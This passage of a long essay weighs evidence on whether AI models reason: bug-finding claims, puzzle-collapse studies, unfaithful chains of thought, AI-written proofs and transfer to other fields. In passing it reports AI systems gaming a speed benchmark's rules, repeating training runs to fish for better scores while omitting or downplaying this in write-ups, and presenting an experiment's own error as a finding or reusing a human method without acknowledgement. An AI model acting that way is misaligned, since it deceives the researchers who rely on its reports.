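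False alarms matter much more when nobody has picked out the relevant code for the model. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, and ten contain a serious bug. A model that flags all ten and 20% of the rest will raise about 2,000 false alarms, so only about one warning in 200 will be real. Fort acknowledges that the experiment did not test whether small models could search a whole program. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that public discussion often went well beyond what AISLE had claimed.

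AISLE then built a simple scanner that goes through entire programs with cheap models. Fort says in *System Over Model* that the scanner found real bugs in the FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels without hand-picked code. An outsider tried it on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models, which anyone can download. *System Over Model, Tested* reports that both models seemed to miss the famous bug at first. A second run found it, but with so many false alarms that the tester started changing the scanner.

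### "Mythos at Home"

In June, Fort made the bolder claim in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE matches Mythos at finding unknown vulnerabilities. The claim relies on public records of who reported each flaw. AISLE and Anthropic each reported three flaws in FreeBSD. In an April release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, AISLE reported five and Anthropic reported one, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier.

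The projects' maintainers confirmed these flaws, so the flaws are good evidence that AISLE's system works. They are weaker evidence that it matches Mythos, because public records leave out flaws not yet disclosed and don't show how long each company searched or how much it spent. Fort also has a product to sell.

The records also don't show that small open models did the work. Fort says only that AISLE used "widely available or open-source-derived models", and according to the April article, the models AISLE had used included Anthropic's. Fort doesn't claim that AISLE matches Mythos at writing exploits or at general reasoning.

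Fort compares finding bugs to looking for lost keys in a huge building, where a hundred competent people who check every room can do as well as one genius who guesses where to look. Anthropic's harness also runs many copies of the model on different files, which Fort takes as a sign that the success came from the system and not from "machine intuition". But Claude, prompted by the harness, decided for itself which files looked most promising and what might be wrong with them.

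### Nine bugs, searched blind

An independent test, *Will It Mythos?* (2026), on the blog "I've done some things", gave the models less help. It used nine bugs that Mythos had found, all believed to have become public after the models were trained. Each model got the code from before the fix. The prompt named the file to examine but did not describe the bug, and the model could read the rest of the project. Most models had one attempt at each bug.

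The best scores were four out of nine, by GPT-5.5, MiMo and a version of Gemma 4, Google's family of small open models. Gemma had some extra attempts because the software running it kept crashing. It found a hard bug that only Claude Opus had found until then. GPT-5.5 Pro found two of the first four bugs before it used up its $100 budget. All the models did worse than the blogger had expected.

These scores may make Mythos look better than it is. The blogger chose nine bugs that Mythos had already found, and nobody counted bugs that other models could find and Mythos had missed. A single attempt also doesn't show what a model could find in a large search. A model with a 10% chance of finding a bug on each independent run would have a 99% chance of finding it at least once in 50 runs.

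The blogger also ran the models in full-featured coding agents instead of a basic harness. None did better, and a couple did worse. This shows that a more elaborate harness doesn't automatically make a model more capable, but it doesn't refute Fort, because coding agents aren't designed to find vulnerabilities.

### What a small model's success implies

If a small model finds a bug that made Mythos famous, the task may need little reasoning, or the small model may be able to reason. Or whoever prepared the test may have already done the hard part.

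The FreeBSD result fits the first and last explanations, because the mistake was a missing length check and the prompt pointed to the length. The OpenBSD result is different. Isolating the code spared the models a long search, but they still had to work out that two apparently contradictory conditions could both be true. Only one of the eight models Fort tested, GPT-OSS-120b, gave the full explanation. OpenAI released it in 2025, before the bug became public, so it can't have memorized the answer. It is called small because it uses only about 5 billion of its roughly 120 billion parameters for each token.

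Larger models also don't always perform better. In another of Fort's tests, a short program appeared to pass a user's input to a database but discarded it. GPT-OSS-20b traced the program's steps correctly, while the larger GPT-OSS-120b and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got them wrong.

People who cite bugs found by small models to show that bug hunting needs no reasoning are assuming that small models can't reason. The same results could mean that some ability to reason is now widely available in models that are cheap to run.

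## Right answers, reasoning and understanding

Three of the small models that Stanislav Fort tested were right about the FreeBSD bug but gave the same verdict on the repaired code. Some sceptics suspect that larger models are often right in a similar way. They accept that the answers, including the famous ones, are correct, but deny that reasoning produced them.

### The argument from process

The sceptical argument goes roughly like this:

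1. To reason is to reach a conclusion through steps that follow from one another, and to reach it because of those steps.
2. When researchers test the steps that models write down, many turn out to be invalid, irrelevant or unnecessary for the answer.
3. The models are therefore not reasoning, even when their answers are right.

The first premise is close to the ordinary meaning of "reasoning". A pupil who copies the right answer from a neighbour hasn't reasoned, and a pupil who makes two mistakes that cancel out has reasoned badly. Subbarao Kambhampati gives a reason to expect the second premise to be true. He told Quanta Magazine that, because of how developers train language models, describing the steps before giving a solution is "a much harder task than just guessing the solution".

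Proponents often reply that results matter more than process. Sébastien Bubeck finds it "more interesting and more productive" to discuss what the models can do. Melanie Mitchell, who is more sceptical, partly supports him with the example of AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It relies on statistical associations that nobody can spell out, and it seems to work. Good results are a good reason to use a model, but they don't show that it reasons. People find AlphaFold useful without claiming that it reasons about proteins.

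A better version of the proponents' view is that reliable performance is evidence of how the answers are produced. Teachers can't look inside a pupil's head, so they set new problems. A pupil who keeps getting them right almost certainly has a sound method, because copying and lucky mistakes rarely keep giving right answers when the questions change. If this view is correct, the way to settle the matter is to vary problems systematically and see when the models fail.

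### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known experiment of this kind came from Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four puzzles, chosen because they could be made harder without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles that number.

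The team compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its chain of thought. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, and a simulator checked every move. The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on easy puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on hard ones.

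Failing at hard puzzles doesn't show that a system can't reason, but some details of the failures were strange:

- Giving a model the solution method, so that it only had to carry out the steps, did not help.
- As the puzzles approached the point of collapse, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, though they had plenty of room left.
- Claude nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11.
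- Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

The last result is odd because the shortest solution for twelve disks begins with the same 1,023 moves that solve the ten-disk puzzle. If Claude was following that solution, it failed at a sequence of moves it had got right in the smaller puzzle, which a system reliably applying a rule wouldn't do.

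### Objections and repeat tests

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment. The comment credits Claude Opus, one of the criticized company's models, with most of the writing. It makes three main objections.

Lawsen's most damaging objection concerns the river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of actors and agents share a small boat and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, but Apple had tested such cases and marked the models wrong. Lawsen also argues that models cut their answers short because the full list of moves would be so long. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes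 32,767 moves, they nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible river crossings and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks. They have a good answer to the objection about length, because the models made mistakes long before they reached the length limit. With eight disks, the models typically made their first wrong move at about move 40 of 255. The successful programs are also weak evidence of reasoning, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook example and the models had probably seen the code many times.

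Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both disputed puzzles on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time, which removed the problem of long answers, but the model still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi from about eight disks. When they used only river crossings that have a solution, it handled as many as 100 pairs with a boat for four. Those crossings take up to 200 moves, but they can be solved by repeatedly sending two pairs across and having one pair bring the boat back. The hardest cases had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, and few sequences of moves solve them. Apple's critics were therefore right about the river crossings with many pairs, but not about the Tower of Hanoi.

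### Collapse or accumulated slips

A sudden collapse looks like evidence that a model never had a method. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a less dramatic explanation. They suggest that a model may have roughly the right procedure but carry it out slightly inaccurately, and that the inaccuracies build up until one of them produces a wrong token. Their formula for the chance of a completely correct answer has two adjustable numbers, *r* for the amount of noise and *q* for the number of ways to go wrong. When *q* is 2, it simplifies to

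accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

where *c* is the length of the task. Suppose *r* is 0.0001, a value chosen here for illustration, and *c* is the number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi.

| Disks | Moves | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | almost 100% |
| 6 | 63 | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 46% |
| 8 | 255 | 14% |
| 9 | 511 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1% |

The model in this example uses the same method and has the same noise throughout. Its accuracy still seems to drop sharply at seven or eight disks, because each added disk doubles the number of moves.

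Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It usually fitted very well but failed completely in one case. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which made two of the models, but the data are public. The theory makes the collapse much weaker evidence against reasoning, since a person who wrote out 1,023 moves without checking them would probably make a mistake too. But the theory doesn't readily explain why Claude went wrong earlier with twelve disks than with ten.

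Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, extended Apple's approach to nine puzzles, including sudoku and the Rubik's Cube. They tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro, and also found that accuracy dropped abruptly once a puzzle passed a certain difficulty. They assume that accuracy would decline gradually in a system that really reasons, but collapse in one that relies on pattern matching. The table shows why this is a poor test. They themselves point out that if each move has the same small chance of error, success at the Tower of Hanoi will fall sharply as the number of disks grows.

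### Do newer models still fail?

Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong". He attributed them to a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards "do not suffer from this issue". He gave no figures, but said it would be interesting to repeat the experiments.

Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a different task. A hidden rule turns a string of zeros and ones into a single 0 or 1. The rule has many terms, and each is "on" only when its own switch and three particular digits are all 1. The output is 1 if an odd number of terms are on. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 new examples, and has to find the next term from 220 possibilities.

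It can do this by working out the effect of the known terms on each example, removing that effect, and finding which three digits explain what remains. With 127 known terms, this takes about 4,000 simple checks. The researchers generated the rules at random, so the models can't have memorized the answers.

| Known terms | Sol, no tools | Sol, running code | Opus, no tools | Opus, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
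| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Bubeck may be right about Apple's puzzles, which this experiment didn't include. But without tools, newer models still do badly at long enough calculations, even when every step is simple.

The results with tools support the proponents' case. To write a working program, a model had to devise a method for a problem it had almost certainly never seen, which is more impressive than reproducing textbook code for the Tower of Hanoi. The program then did the repetitive work. Koplow and colleagues also let two smaller models solve one step with code, then left the successful program in view but stopped them from running code on the next step. Both models fell to the level of random guessing because they couldn't carry out the method themselves.

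Shojaee and colleagues did not allow tools. They compared this to an exam in which students do integrals by hand, because the teacher already has the answers and wants to see whether the students understand. That's reasonable for their puzzles. But they also say that tools become valuable when nobody has supplied the code and a model has to work out how to write it, which is close to what happened here. These models did well if reasoning mainly means finding a method that works, but they are poor reasoners without a computer if it includes making 4,000 checks without a mistake.

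### Shortcuts in visual puzzles

A model can also get the right answer with a method that its testers didn't intend. Beger, Yi, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, with 480 puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside" and "above". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to state the rule as well as produce the grid.

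When the models received the grids as numbers, each standing for a colour, o3 got 77% right, compared with 73% for people who saw pictures. But the best models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did. In one puzzle, the idea was to pick the colour in the middle. Claude instead looked for the rarest colours, put their code numbers in order and took the second smallest. The rule fitted the examples and happened to produce the right answer.

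Such a rule would soon fail on other puzzles about the middle of something, so a high score overstates how well the model grasps the concept. But using the rule doesn't show that the model failed to reason. A few examples always fit many rules, and Claude found one of them. People saw only colours, so they had no reason to think about code numbers, whereas Claude saw only the numbers. The designers attached no meaning to the order of the numbers, but it was a real pattern in Claude's input.

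The models did far worse when the puzzles were shown as pictures, and o3's accuracy fell to about 6%. Yet a substantial share of their rules still captured the intended idea, so they had often worked out what to do but couldn't produce the grid correctly. The final answers therefore understated the models' ability with pictures and overstated it in the other format.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, created 1,600 new puzzles of this type and gave each one ten test grids, so that a model with an accidental rule would probably fail on some of them. The best open model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right overall, 83% on puzzles about centres and 33% on puzzles about counting. But every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

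A score near 24% is low, but if the model had an independent 63% chance of getting each grid right, it would get all ten right on only about 1% of puzzles. The higher score means that it grasped some rules firmly and others weakly, which fits the idea that it has a sound method for some puzzles but not all.

The researchers also looked at the numbers inside the models as the models worked on the puzzles. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, produced similar internal patterns even when the scenes and rules were quite different. The patterns corresponded less closely to broader concepts such as "inside and outside". This suggests that the models form some abstractions of their own, narrower than those the designers had in mind. Similar patterns don't prove that the models use these abstractions to find their answers. To test that, researchers would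 have to alter the patterns and see whether the answers changed.

### Written steps that make no difference

Other experiments examine the chain of thought. Kambhampati's group trained models to solve mazes by writing out a search and then giving a path. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) describes one set of 50,000 mazes on 30 × 30 grids. The written search followed A*, a standard algorithm that keeps a list of places to explore and estimates how far each one is from the goal. Because A* has exact rules, a program could check every line.

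The researchers then trained other models on mazes that each came with the correct path but a search swapped in from a different maze. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), the group's position paper, reports that models trained only on swapped searches found paths about as well as those trained on correct ones, and sometimes better. Models did worse only when their training mixed swapped and correct searches. According to Quanta Magazine, even models trained only on correct searches sometimes wrote an invalid search followed by a correct path.

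In the swapped case, the text described a different maze, so its content can't have led the model to the right path. But training on swapped searches also teaches a model to find paths without relying on the search text, so the result doesn't show that a model trained on useful steps doesn't use them. These models were also imitating an algorithm that the researchers had chosen, while commercial reasoning models develop their own methods through trial and reward.

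In 2024, researchers at New York University replaced the chain of thought with rows of dots. Quanta Magazine reports that the dots could work in its place. A model performs a new round of calculation for every token it processes, including a dot, so more tokens give it more room to calculate, regardless of their content. William Merrill, one of the researchers, concluded that "there's no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful".

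Dots can help with calculations that a model can do in parallel, but they are a poor substitute for text when each step depends on the one before, as in a long proof. They record nothing that the model can read back, whereas a model that writes "so *x* must be even" can use that result 10,000 tokens later.

A 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, tested ordinary chains of thought from leading open models. Quanta Magazine reports that between 30% and 60% of the steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answers to mathematics questions, and that removing half the steps barely hurt performance. Some of these low-impact steps may still have been sensible. A check that finds no mistake doesn't change the answer, and if a model proves something in two ways, removing either proof makes no difference.

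### Why an unfaithful explanation can follow real reasoning

A chain of thought is unfaithful if it misdescribes how the model reached its answer. These experiments are good evidence that this happens, but they are not enough to establish the sceptical argument's conclusion. The argument draws a conclusion about the model from a second premise about the text, so it also assumes that any reasoning the model did would appear in the text.

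That assumption is doubtful because it doesn't hold for people. Suppose a child adds 27 and 48 by changing them to 30 and 45, then writes out the original sum in columns because the teacher wants it that way. The written steps didn't produce the answer, but the child still reasoned. A model also does a great deal of calculation that it never writes down, and some of that could be reasoning. In the swapped mazes, a model that finds the right path after writing about the wrong maze must have used some of this unwritten calculation to find it.

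A correct maze solution could have come from a sound internal method or from a collection of rough rules that work on most mazes, and the experiments with traces don't show which. They do undermine the use of a chain of thought as proof of reasoning. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that people could read the chain of thought behind the unit distance proof and see human-like reasoning. But OpenAI had published a rewritten summary, so readers couldn't see the original text, let alone know whether it described what the model had done. Pavel Izmailov, who was on Anthropic's first team for reasoning models, doubts that the usual training gives models any incentive to make their chains of thought faithful.

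Unlike a chain of thought, the steps of a finished proof are part of the answer, so they have to be valid even if everything the model wrote beforehand was what Kambhampati calls "mumblings". A person can recite a valid proof in a language they don't understand, but only if someone else wrote it first, and an open problem has no existing proof to recite.

### Proofs that people can understand

Another objection concerns the people who read a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be something people can understand and share. Their argument, applied to the Riemann hypothesis, runs roughly as follows:

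1. A proof gives mathematicians a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word, because in principle they can check it for themselves.
2. To do this, it must be intelligible, so that a person can grasp its ideas, and shareable, so that people can explain and discuss them.
3. The Riemann code is neither.
4. It therefore fails to do an important part of what a proof is for, even if every line is valid.

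This is a demanding idea of proof. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls a much simpler definition from the mathematician David Hilbert, in which a proof is a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, A and "A implies B". By that definition, the Riemann code is as good a proof as any. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that many people see formal proofs as the ideal and that ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes. But they think the large number of machine-made formal proofs may lead mathematicians to reconsider what they want from a proof.

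The first premise is a weaker objection to the Riemann code than it seems. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein describes independently checking the code, as did other mathematicians. This required trusting software, which is more like trusting a calculator than taking another mathematician's word. De Toffoli and Duede also acknowledge that mathematicians routinely rely on one another for tools from outside their own fields.

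Their stronger argument is that the check shows that the hypothesis is true but not why. An explanation lets mathematicians adapt an argument, simplify it or see where it would fail. Terence Tao, quoted by McBurnett, wants mathematicians to focus less on being first to prove something and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result, refereeing it and eventually giving it "its right proof rather than its first proof".

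Software has a similar problem. A program can run perfectly for years without anyone knowing how it works, but anyone who has to change it needs to know which parts depend on which. Maintenance is therefore a good test of understanding. For a doctoral thesis in the 1980s, Letovsky studied programmers as they thought aloud while maintaining software. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) hopes that what researchers have learned about understanding programs will help with proofs, since the two are closely related mathematically.

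The Riemann proof was probably longer than it had to be. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages, according to Levent Alpöge, who admitted that his earlier figure of more than 250,000 was a joke. Alpöge added, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end."

Within two days of the announcement, Rubinstein had written a 265-page draft guide with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to one main inequality, and that inequality to thirteen smaller claims in the language of traditional number theory. It doesn't fully prove any of the thirteen, so it outlines the argument more than it explains it. Rubinstein's page also links to a check of a shortened version of the Lean proof from 25 November.

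### What experts found in the quasi-Riemann proof

De Toffoli and Duede give good grounds for thinking that an unreadable proof is worth less to mathematicians. But its being unreadable doesn't show that whoever or whatever wrote it can't reason. If a mathematician died and left a proof in a private shorthand, it would be of little use until somebody deciphered it, but the mathematician would still have reasoned. Nor does a readable proof show that whatever produced the text can reason, since a photocopier can produce one.

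The quasi-Riemann proof is a useful test because human experts had worked through it within two weeks of its release, as Quanta Magazine reported. It connected old concepts in ways that people had missed, whereas mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new ones. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Jared Duker Lichtman considered it AI's most significant achievement in mathematics up to then, "by quite a margin".

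The complaint about unreadable proofs doesn't apply to this machine-written proof, because mathematicians can learn from it. Some AI proofs are unreadable, but others contain ideas that people recognize and find interesting.

Specialists could describe the proof in terms of a few connected ideas, which would be unlikely if the model had merely put valid steps together. This is some evidence that the model was working with those ideas, although it might have learned to organize proofs this way from human examples. Mathematicians could test its understanding more directly by asking it why the method stops at 7/8, or which steps would fail if they removed one of the assumptions.

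A proof doesn't have to be readable for its author to count as reasoning, because a clearer explanation can't change what the author already did. If readability were required, OpenAI's model would count as having reasoned in October, but Claude's work in November would count as reasoning only once somebody finished a good explanation of the Riemann proof.

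## Whether the ability transfers to other fields

Even if Claude did reason its way to the Riemann proof, a sceptic could still see no reason to expect the same ability in medicine or contract law. For people who care most about breadth, a system's reasoning is general only if it transfers, meaning that the system also succeeds in fields for which nobody specifically trained it.

### What Marcus and Yudkowsky agree on

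Marcus argues against expecting much transfer, roughly as follows:

1. The Riemann proof relied heavily on Lean and mathlib.
2. Both are useful because a computer can check mathematics step by step.
3. Fields like medicine and business have nothing similar, and checking answers there is hard.
4. Success in mathematics is therefore little reason to expect comparable success in those fields.

The first premise is true of the Riemann proof but not of AI's discoveries in general. OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture without Lean, and models that look for bugs mostly test their ideas by running the program. The argument therefore depends more on the difficulty of checking answers than on the lack of a special library.

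How hard it is to check work varies a lot, even within business. Marcus quotes Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving the hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract or "correctly figure out a corporate tax return". Software can already check much of a tax return, such as whether the sums are right and the entries are consistent. A negotiation is much harder to check, because even afterwards nobody knows what a better negotiator would have got.

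Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a more alarming lesson from the same proof. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he expects the methods to extend to testable tasks, including "make AI better at making AI". He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%, which isn't weapons-grade, but the same production line might soon get there. The proof alone is weak evidence for this prediction.

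Marcus and Yudkowsky largely agree that the methods' reach depends on whether people can check the results. Marcus says that methods based on verification have helped more in mathematics than elsewhere, and Yudkowsky expects them to extend to whatever people can test. They disagree about how much people can verify. Marcus thinks verification is "difficult to achieve elsewhere", while Yudkowsky's testable tasks include AI research, which could produce systems that are better at everything else. Yudkowsky also doesn't say that the methods would fail on tasks nobody can test.

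"Testable" is also ambiguous, because a developer needs to check answers to the training problems, while a user wants to check the answer to a new one. Medicine has many old cases in which doctors eventually established the diagnosis, and a developer could use them much as DeepSeek used mathematics questions with known answers. If skill learned from those cases carries over to new patients, medicine is testable enough to train on, even though a doctor seeing a new patient has no answer key and nothing like Lean to check the diagnosis. This would put far more of the economy inside Yudkowsky's boundary than Marcus's comparison with Lean suggests.

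### Fields with cheap checkers

If a model needed only a checker to make discoveries, AI should be speeding up discovery in every field where results are easy to check. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, looked for such changes in public records up to August. It found that reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply.

| Software | Vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026, up to the date shown |
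|---|---|---|
| curl | 9 | 36 (24 June) |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) |

Most of these bugs are not explicitly credited to AI. Only 26 of Microsoft's 1,927 show any sign that AI was involved, though many finders may have used it without mentioning it. Progress in mathematics had probably sped up as well, but METR found this harder to measure.

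METR saw no clear acceleration in optimization, which includes making algorithms faster and compressing data. The chess program Stockfish was still gaining about 50 rating points a year, and the only change credited to a language model made it 0.6% faster. Nobody had improved the record for compressing a fixed file of Wikipedia text since October 2023. A computer can check an entry almost perfectly by unpacking the file and comparing it with the original.

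METR finds this puzzling, because in January Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported beating the best known results on all five optimization problems they tried, at trivial cost. METR suggests that people may have spent far more on looking for vulnerabilities, that companies may be keeping better algorithms secret, or that the records may be too patchy to show a change. Yudkowsky's claim could still be true if any of these is right. METR also suggests that language models may simply find some fields harder than others, which would mean a good checker isn't enough. The data end before the release of GPT-6 Astra and the later Claude models, so they can't show whether optimization has sped up since.

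A checker can also have loopholes. Speed and accuracy tests are easy to run automatically, but they are much easier to fool than Lean. One contest asks for the fastest way to train a program to classify small images with 94% accuracy. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes giving several models 100 million tokens each to try to beat the record of 1.98 seconds. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 failed, but Claude Fable found a real improvement that cut the time to 1.828 seconds. It also gamed the rules, sometimes knowingly, so people had to regrade its work.

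### Inventing a training method

Yudkowsky's own example, AI that improves AI, has had a more direct test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way of training language models. For comparison, the researchers chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper about it. Each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and no internet access.

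By a generous measure, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared results after similar amounts of time. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique produced no real improvement.

Fable 5 and Sol could check a method by training a model and measuring its score. But each check took a lot of computation, and chance affected the result. Both repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned them only briefly, and Sol's omitted its own.

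If chance gives each score a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will score about 1.5 points above the method's true level, on average. Retrying with the proof checker Lean carries no such risk, because Lean rejects an invalid proof no matter how many attempts are made. With a noisy test, a system that keeps trying will eventually get a false success and needs enough judgement to distrust it. Mathematics requires less of this judgement than experimental science does, so the proofs are weak evidence that models have it.

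GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out after the paper, which was probably in their training data, but they too had difficulty carrying out the research idea. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to use the method but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments.

The standard was also high, because Epoch AI compared the models with a published invention that had worked. Most human researchers with the same budget might not have matched it either. The models' failure is good evidence that AI can't yet replace AI researchers, but weaker evidence that it lacks general reasoning ability.

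AI does seem to be speeding up AI research in practice. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a later METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. This is compatible with Epoch AI's result if the models speed up the engineering while people supply much of the judgement. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes that division of labour, in which AI systems write code, run experiments and test some of their own ideas, but people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

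### Work that people have to judge

Many tasks have no automatic checker. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports tests of models on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics. Each task came with a list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet. In October, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

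The AI systems did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The program ran without errors, so Astra had to ask whether the result made sense to notice the mistake.

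In November, Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, though. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference is a serious handicap where no outside checker exists, because a system can't easily improve its work if it can't recognize better work.

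A score of zero under an all-or-nothing standard exaggerates how far a model falls short, because missing one requirement fails the whole task. If a task had 20 requirements and a model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it would meet them all only 2% of the time. At 98% per requirement, it would succeed 67% of the time. A model could therefore go from almost never finishing a task acceptably to usually doing so without acquiring any new kind of ability.

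According to Hong and colleagues, Epoch AI dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The results therefore leave out a task that a model had succeeded at.

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that comes up with ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference. The workshop accepts 70% of submissions, so passing is only modest evidence of good research.

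The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. It consists of real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index first came out. The newer models also had better harnesses, so the rise isn't entirely due to the models themselves. Even so, AI has improved quickly at work that only people can grade, which is evidence against the view that progress is limited to work that can be checked automatically. The low success rate is stronger evidence against the view that the models are already general.

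### Sciences that depend on data

In *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, a neuroscientist who blogs as Neuroskeptic (2026) argues that Lean let Claude build the proof from smaller, completely reliable results. Scientists depend on data, which they can never trust completely, and in biology a lack of proofs is almost never what holds them back. Neuroskeptic expects faster progress in physics, where getting the mathematics right is a large part of the work.

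We should expect AI to make slow progress in biology whether or not it can reason generally, because even a perfect reasoner would get stuck if nobody had done the necessary experiments. Slow progress is therefore weak evidence about the models' reasoning ability. A fairer test would give a model and a group of biologists the same data and compare their conclusions.

### What correlated scores would show

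People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on very different ones. Somebody with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be good at puzzles about shapes. Many psychologists explain this by a general ability that contributes to both. If AI models that did well in mathematics also did well in law and medicine, one could similarly argue that a general ability contributes to their performance in all three.

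The simplest mathematical version is

score on test *j* = *a*ⱼ*g* + *s*ⱼ

where *g* is the model's general ability, *a*ⱼ is how strongly the test depends on it, and *s*ⱼ is whatever is specific to that test. If *g* and the scores are in standard units and the specific parts are unrelated to *g* and to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their values of *a*. Values of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72.

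Scores in two fields can also be highly correlated without a common ability. Suppose a company trains its models on mathematics and law separately, and adds more training in both every month. Newer models will score higher in both fields, so the scores will be closely correlated even if nothing learned in one field helps in the other. Comparing models from about the same time removes much of this effect.

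The news site ProPakistani reports that Epoch AI's index combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale of capability. Researchers can combine scores this way whether or not a single ability lies behind them. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Training on checkable problems therefore coincided with much faster progress on a broad measure, as one would expect if the skill transferred. But the index includes mathematics and software, so some of the rise may have come directly from the fields that developers trained on.

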